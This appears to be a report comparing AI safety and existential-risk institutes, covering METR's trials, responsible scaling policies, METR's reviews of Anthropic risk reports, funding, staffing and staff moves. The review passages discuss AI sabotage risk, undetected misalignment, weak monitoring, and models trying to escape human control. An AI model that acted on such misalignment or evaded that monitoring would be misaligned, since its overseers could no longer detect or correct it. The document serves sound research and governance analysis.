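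METR began a larger experiment with newer tools later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. METR then redesigned the experiment. The original slowdown is therefore a finding about early 2025, not a description of current models.

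METR studies only AI, but it borrowed the randomised trial from medicine and the social sciences. This weakens the breadth hypothesis's claim about borrowing methods.

### The first safety frameworks

METR's largest effect on companies came from an idea that Barnes's team developed while it was still part of ARC. Developers did not know which dangerous abilities their next model would have, so they could not sensibly apply the strictest safeguards to every model or wait until harm occurred. The team proposed that a company decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous, test for them regularly, state which protections it would need before going further, and pause if it could not provide them in time. The team called this a responsible scaling policy, the forerunner of today's safety frameworks.

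Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, the same month METR's team explained the idea publicly. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also that May, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, and European and Californian rules later made them compulsory for some developers. METR describes its own role modestly, saying that it "prototyped" the approach and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it.

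Others have built on METR's work, and few ideas from the twelve organisations have had as much practical effect. METR doesn't deserve all the credit, because Anthropic had to work out its own thresholds and safeguards, and governments had other advisers. The promise to pause has proved the weakest part, and Anthropic dropped its version in the 2026 rewrite that GovAI's researchers examined.

The frameworks METR inspired rely on tests to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without reliable tests, a company does not know when to apply the safeguards, so METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol also matter for these frameworks.

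### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

METR also checks companies' arguments that their models are safe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of models automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. By then METR had also tried a wider exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

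The most important review so far is of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe and widespread undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the report's public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker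 than outsiders could tell.

Their reassurance is temporary because the argument that a model is not yet capable enough to do great harm weakens with each improvement. If the model were instead safe because it was well aligned, a more capable successor trained in the same way might be safe too. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

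Two weeks later METR published work based on much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Readers cannot fully check this because, as the study discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

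### Access and independence

METR gained greater access through an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, but it can remove confidential information. METR may say when Anthropic has done so and whether the missing material affected the findings.

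Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already answered no in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such arrangements for every leading developer. Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to give up a client's audit.

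METR handles conflicts of interest by disclosing those it cannot remove and refusing the companies' money. Its critical reviews show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, which is better evidence of independence than a policy. But some of METR's money, like GovAI's, comes from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, and METR could not do most of this work if companies cut off its access. Amodei compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. The government behind those supervisors can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

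In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make safety claims precise enough to prove wrong. Even an auditor with full independence and legal powers would therefore have no agreed standard to apply.

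## Publications, staff, money and policy roles compared

There is no agreed standard for judging risk institutes. Researchers can count publications, spending, staff and policy posts at most of the twelve organisations, but each count favours some of them for reasons that have little to do with the value of their work.

### Papers that mention existential risk

Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic count of research on global catastrophic and existential risk. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents that use either term in the title, the abstract or, if available, the full text. They found 3,437 documents, with the yearly number growing from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

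They sorted the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same earlier works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too. If two papers both cite a famous book that 200 documents in the collection cite, the book adds 1/200 to the strength of their link. An obscure report that only those two papers cite adds 1/2. This groups papers that draw on the same specialised literature, even though nearly everyone in the field cites a few founding texts.

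Jehn and colleagues then dropped documents with few or no links to the rest, and groups on unrelated topics, such as the threat an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology. AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's documents, with climate change close behind. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, possibly because specialists had studied it for decades, using their own terminology, before anyone wrote about "existential risk".

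Most papers in the AI cluster, including the one on FHI's racing model, concern the dangers of advanced AI. Some argue that people exaggerate these dangers and should worry more about biotechnology or nuclear weapons. Others deal with present harms or whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. For technical work on corrigibility and learning human preferences, the examples Jehn and colleagues give include an overview by Andrew Critch and David Krueger but not the original papers.

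The number of documents fell in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Only the pandemics cluster grew that year, which suggests that researchers left other risks to work on COVID-19, as some at FHI did. This fits the breadth hypothesis, since people who study risk in general can change subject in an emergency. But many life scientists also switched to COVID-19, so this ability is not unique to multi-hazard institutes.

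Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger, who studies food supplies after a catastrophe, wrote more of the documents than anyone else. Many of the most prolific authors work at GCRI, CSER, FHI or ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a disaster. By this measure GCRI, which never had more than five core staff, looks like one of the most productive of the twelve organisations. The order is different when ranked by citations, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more than the field's founding papers or Ord's *The Precipice*. The catalogue records authors' universities but not their institutes, so it can't be used to calculate an exact total for FHI or CSER.

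Authors in the United States and Britain produced about 60 per cent of the publications, and about three-quarters of all authors were men. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. All twelve organisations are in the same two countries, so comparing them cannot show whether institutes elsewhere would have chosen different risks or methods.

The search terms explain much of the multi-hazard institutes' lead, since technical papers on AI often contain neither term. A CSER researcher who studies volcanoes has reason to write "global catastrophic risk" because the phrase connects volcanoes to the rest of the institute's work. Even a search for technical terms can miss relevant papers. In 2021 Michael Cohen of FHI and two co-authors published a method for an AI system to learn safely by imitating people. They explained on a forum that it was meant to deal with mesa-optimisers, but the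 word never appears in the paper. Bibliographic coupling adds to the problem, because a technical paper that cites mostly computer science will have weak links to the rest of the collection.

A researcher can avoid these problems by selecting papers by organisation instead of by the words they contain. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew part of its sample of AI safety papers from a list of organisations that includes CHAI, CAIS, GovAI, METR and MIRI. This method finds proofs and experiments whatever words they use, but someone has to choose the organisations, and could easily leave out an institute best known for studying many risks, even if several of its staff work on AI full-time.

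### What each institute produced for its money

From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous analyst published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations for people deciding where to donate. The analyst had a background in institutional investment and assessed the institutes much as an investor assesses companies. They judged each institute's papers from the past year and compared them with its spending. From 2018, they also compared each institute's reserves with its next budget to see how soon it would need more money.

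The analyst usually credited a co-written paper to the first author's institute, so *Future Proof* appears under FHI, although people from several other organisations contributed. The analyst gave high scores to research that nobody else was likely to do, and little credit to conferences, campaigns and private advice, partly because their effects are hard to measure. The analyst also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that taking policy arguments to the general public probably did harm. FLI's open letters and CLTR's briefings could not have scored well under these criteria.

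The reviews also gave no credit for work on other risks. The analyst said so and named FHI, CSER and GCRI as the institutes this affected most.

In 2016 the analyst thought FHI's research was more likely to be useful because it dealt more directly with the problem, but thought MIRI's was harder to replace. MIRI spent about $1.75 million that year and FHI about $1.4 million. The analyst gave to both, with somewhat more to MIRI, and made a smaller donation to GCRI. In 2017 the analyst gave mainly to MIRI and to GCRI, as GCRI had published a good deal on a budget of only about $117,000. FHI had asked not to be assessed.

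GCRI's success is the most interesting of these results because it was at a disadvantage: only its AI work counted, not its research on nuclear war and food supplies. This is evidence that an institute can produce useful work on AI cheaply without specialising in it, although the evidence is weak because it rests on one donor's opinion.

Secrecy made later comparisons harder. MIRI published almost nothing in 2018, and the analyst could not tell whether it was doing valuable work in private. In 2021 FHI could not share its finances because Oxford had barred it from raising money. By then many of the organisations whose research the analyst most admired were companies, already had enough money or disclosed too little. The analyst donated that year to a fund that supports individual researchers and small projects. The analyst had asked the organisations which other group they most wanted funded,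 and this fund was the clear favourite, though some of them may have hoped for grants from it.

The table takes the works on AI that the analyst discussed under each institute in 2021 and divides them by the institute's spending.

| Institute | Spending in 2021 | Works on AI discussed | Works per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCRI | $415,000 | 5 | 12.0 |
| CHAI | $1.25 million | 12 | 9.6 |
| CSER | $1.3 million | 5 | 3.8 |
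| MIRI | About $7.5 million | 4 | 0.5 |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the institutes. MIRI's four works include two discussions and the announcement of a prize, but also a new mathematical theory of cause and effect that the analyst thought excellent. The count gives that theory the same weight as GCRI's short introduction to collective action. CHAI's twelve works are a sample from a much longer list, and its professors also hold university posts. CSER's spending covers every risk it studies. In 2017 the analyst guessed that a little under half of CSER's budget went on AI. If the share were half, CSER's figure for 2021 would double to about 8.

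The analyst also had conflicts of interest. Earlier reviews disclosed a summer fellowship at MIRI, a job application to FHI, and friends at several of the institutes. The 2021 review mentioned many more conflicts that the analyst could not describe individually.

### How many people work on AI safety

The 2025 survey of AI safety organisations estimated that in 2022 the whole field had about 300 full-time equivalents working on technical safety and 100 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. By 2025 technical staff had doubled to about 600 and non-technical staff had grown fivefold to about 500, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search.

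The twelve organisations make up about a tenth of this total. The survey puts the six AI-only institutes at about 100 people combined, and FLI, CLTR and CSER together at 18 people working on AI. It leaves out RAND and GCRI. Much of the rest of the field works in governments and companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has an estimated 75 people, the European AI Office 50, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind 40 each.

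By these figures, the AI-only institutes have more than five times as many people as the others, but the ratio falls to a little over two to one if FLI's own staff list and the higher estimate for CHAI replace the survey's figures. The survey also omits academics who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation, and it includes people at safety organisations who work on something else.

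### The latest figures side by side

Few of the institutes publish their staff, spending and division of work for the same year, so the table gives the latest figure available for each.

| Institute | Staff | Yearly spending | Share of work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | About 40 (2020) | $1.4 million (2016) | About 8 of 26 technical reports |
| CSER | 18 (2025) | $1.3 million (planned, 2022) | About 3 people (2025) |
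| GCRI | 1 core member (2024) | $350,000 (planned, 2022) | No figure |
| RAND | No figure for its AI teams | More than $15 million in grants for AI and biosecurity (2023) | A small part |
| CLTR | 5 on AI (2025) | No total; $1.9 million from one donor (2021) | One of several subjects |
| FLI | 38 (2026) | $46.2 million (2025) | Nearly all |
| GovAI | 40 (2025) | $11.9 million (2025) | All |
| MIRI | 5 on advocacy (2025) | $6 million (planned, 2022) | All |
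| CHAI | 10 to 18 (2025) | $1.75 million (planned, 2022) | All, though not all on safety |
| CAIS | 10 (2025) | $0.8 million (2022) | All |
| ARC | 4 (2025) | No figure | All |
| METR | 33, besides leaders and policy staff (2026) | No figure | All |

RAND's total budget, which covers many other subjects, is much larger than any figure in the table. Among the other institutes, FLI has the highest spending listed. Its remit covers many risks, but it now works almost entirely on AI. It gave more than half of its spending to others as grants, leaving $19.5 million for its own work. Classing FLI by its stated remit makes multi-hazard institutes look rich, while classing it by what its staff do makes nearly all the money appear to be with the AI specialists.

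Staff numbers are also hard to compare, because some include visitors or administrators, and CHAI's doctoral students are difficult to count as full-time staff. A university may provide buildings and services that an independent institute has to buy, so the same budget can pay for different amounts of research.

The present gap in spending is recent. In late 2021 GovAI had $3.5 million and expected it to last two to three years, which implies spending of between $1.2 million and $1.8 million a year. CSER and CHAI were spending similar amounts at the time. By 2025 GovAI was spending roughly seven to ten times as much as in 2021. All three had studied AI throughout, so studying AI cannot by itself explain why GovAI grew so much faster.

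At the end of 2021, CHAI had enough cash and promised grants to cover about six years of planned spending. MIRI had enough for about five years, partly because of large cryptocurrency gifts, and GCRI had enough for less than two. CSER's existing grants were all due to end by mid-2024. MIRI and CHAI could therefore plan long projects, while people at GCRI and CSER had to spend more of their time looking for grants.

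Some donors supported broader work. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, gave $1.2 million to ALLFED and $1.9 million to CLTR, the latter more than CSER and GCRI together spent that year. But about 70 per cent of the fund's grants that year went to work related to AI. By 2025 a large share of the money for catastrophic risk research was going to AI, and ALLFED was preparing to cut much of its programme. If researchers on other hazards leave the field, AI specialists will have fewer people to ask about viruses or nuclear command.

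### Who wrote the international report

Governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI after the Bletchley Park summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that assessment. Its list of contributors shows whom the organisers regarded as experts and presents every institute in the same way.

Besides the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the list names 33 writers. Fourteen give a university as their affiliation, and only two give one of the twelve organisations. Sam Manning is at GovAI, an AI-only institute, and Richard Moulange is at CLTR, a multi-hazard institute. Two writers are far too few to show that either kind of institute has more influence.

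The affiliation count also misses people. Stuart Russell, one of 24 senior advisers, is listed under Berkeley, not CHAI. One writer is listed under Cambridge and another under Berkeley, without the centre, if any, they belong to. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, now works at the French research institute Inria but was publishing at FHI in 2020. Her time at FHI may have helped prepare her for the job, but FHI gets no credit for that in an affiliation count.

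Reviewers came from more of the twelve institutes. GovAI, RAND and CLTR commented on the report as organisations. Individual reviewers included Markus Anderljung, Alan Chan and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Bengio and colleagues do not record what each reviewer changed, so counting reviewers gives major and minor contributions equal weight.

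The writers had full control over the text, but the report makes no policy recommendations. Being listed as a writer is therefore weaker evidence of influence than Anderljung's part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice.

### Where people went

Staff moves connect the institutes to governments and companies more directly than reports do. No organisation keeps a full record of these moves, so the table gives only well-known examples.

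| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | FHI's governance team | UK AI Security Institute, chief technology officer |
| Paul Christiano | ARC | US AI Safety Institute, head of AI safety |
| Tony Barrett | GCRI | US Department of Homeland Security |
| Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott | White House | RAND |
| Jan Leike | FHI | DeepMind, then OpenAI |
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI | Google DeepMind |
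| Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan | CHAI | Google DeepMind |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Anthropic |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | ARC, then METR |
| Jess Whittlestone | CSER | CLTR |

Both kinds of institute have supplied governments with staff. Leung's case is hard to classify, because the governance team was then still part of FHI. Most of the moves to companies in the table began at AI-only institutes, as one would expect, since a company that builds AI has more use for someone who has studied reward learning than for someone who has studied volcanic risk. Barrett, however, had modeled both nuclear war and AI catastrophe, which is useful experience for a department that prepares for many kinds of disaster.

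A move can help or harm the institute that loses the person. GovAI lost its founder when Dafoe left, but gained an ally at a leading company. Barrett's departure reduced GCRI to one core member. The public may benefit if the new employer acts on the person's advice, but employees often cannot discuss that advice in public. Moves in the other direction are easier to assess. Barnes learned how a leading company worked and then built an organisation that tests such companies' models and publishes the results.

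Paper counts also become a worse measure of an institute's success when its researchers move to companies. Shah's later papers count as Google DeepMind's output, but they would have counted as CHAI's if he had stayed. An institute that trains people well and then loses them to companies can therefore look less productive than one whose staff get no outside offers.

The UK AI Security Institute has ties to these organisations because it employs Leung, funds CLTR's observatory of AI incidents and gives money to METR. A policy that one of these organisations proposes and the government adopts may therefore have had supporters in both from the start, which makes it harder to tell who persuaded whom.
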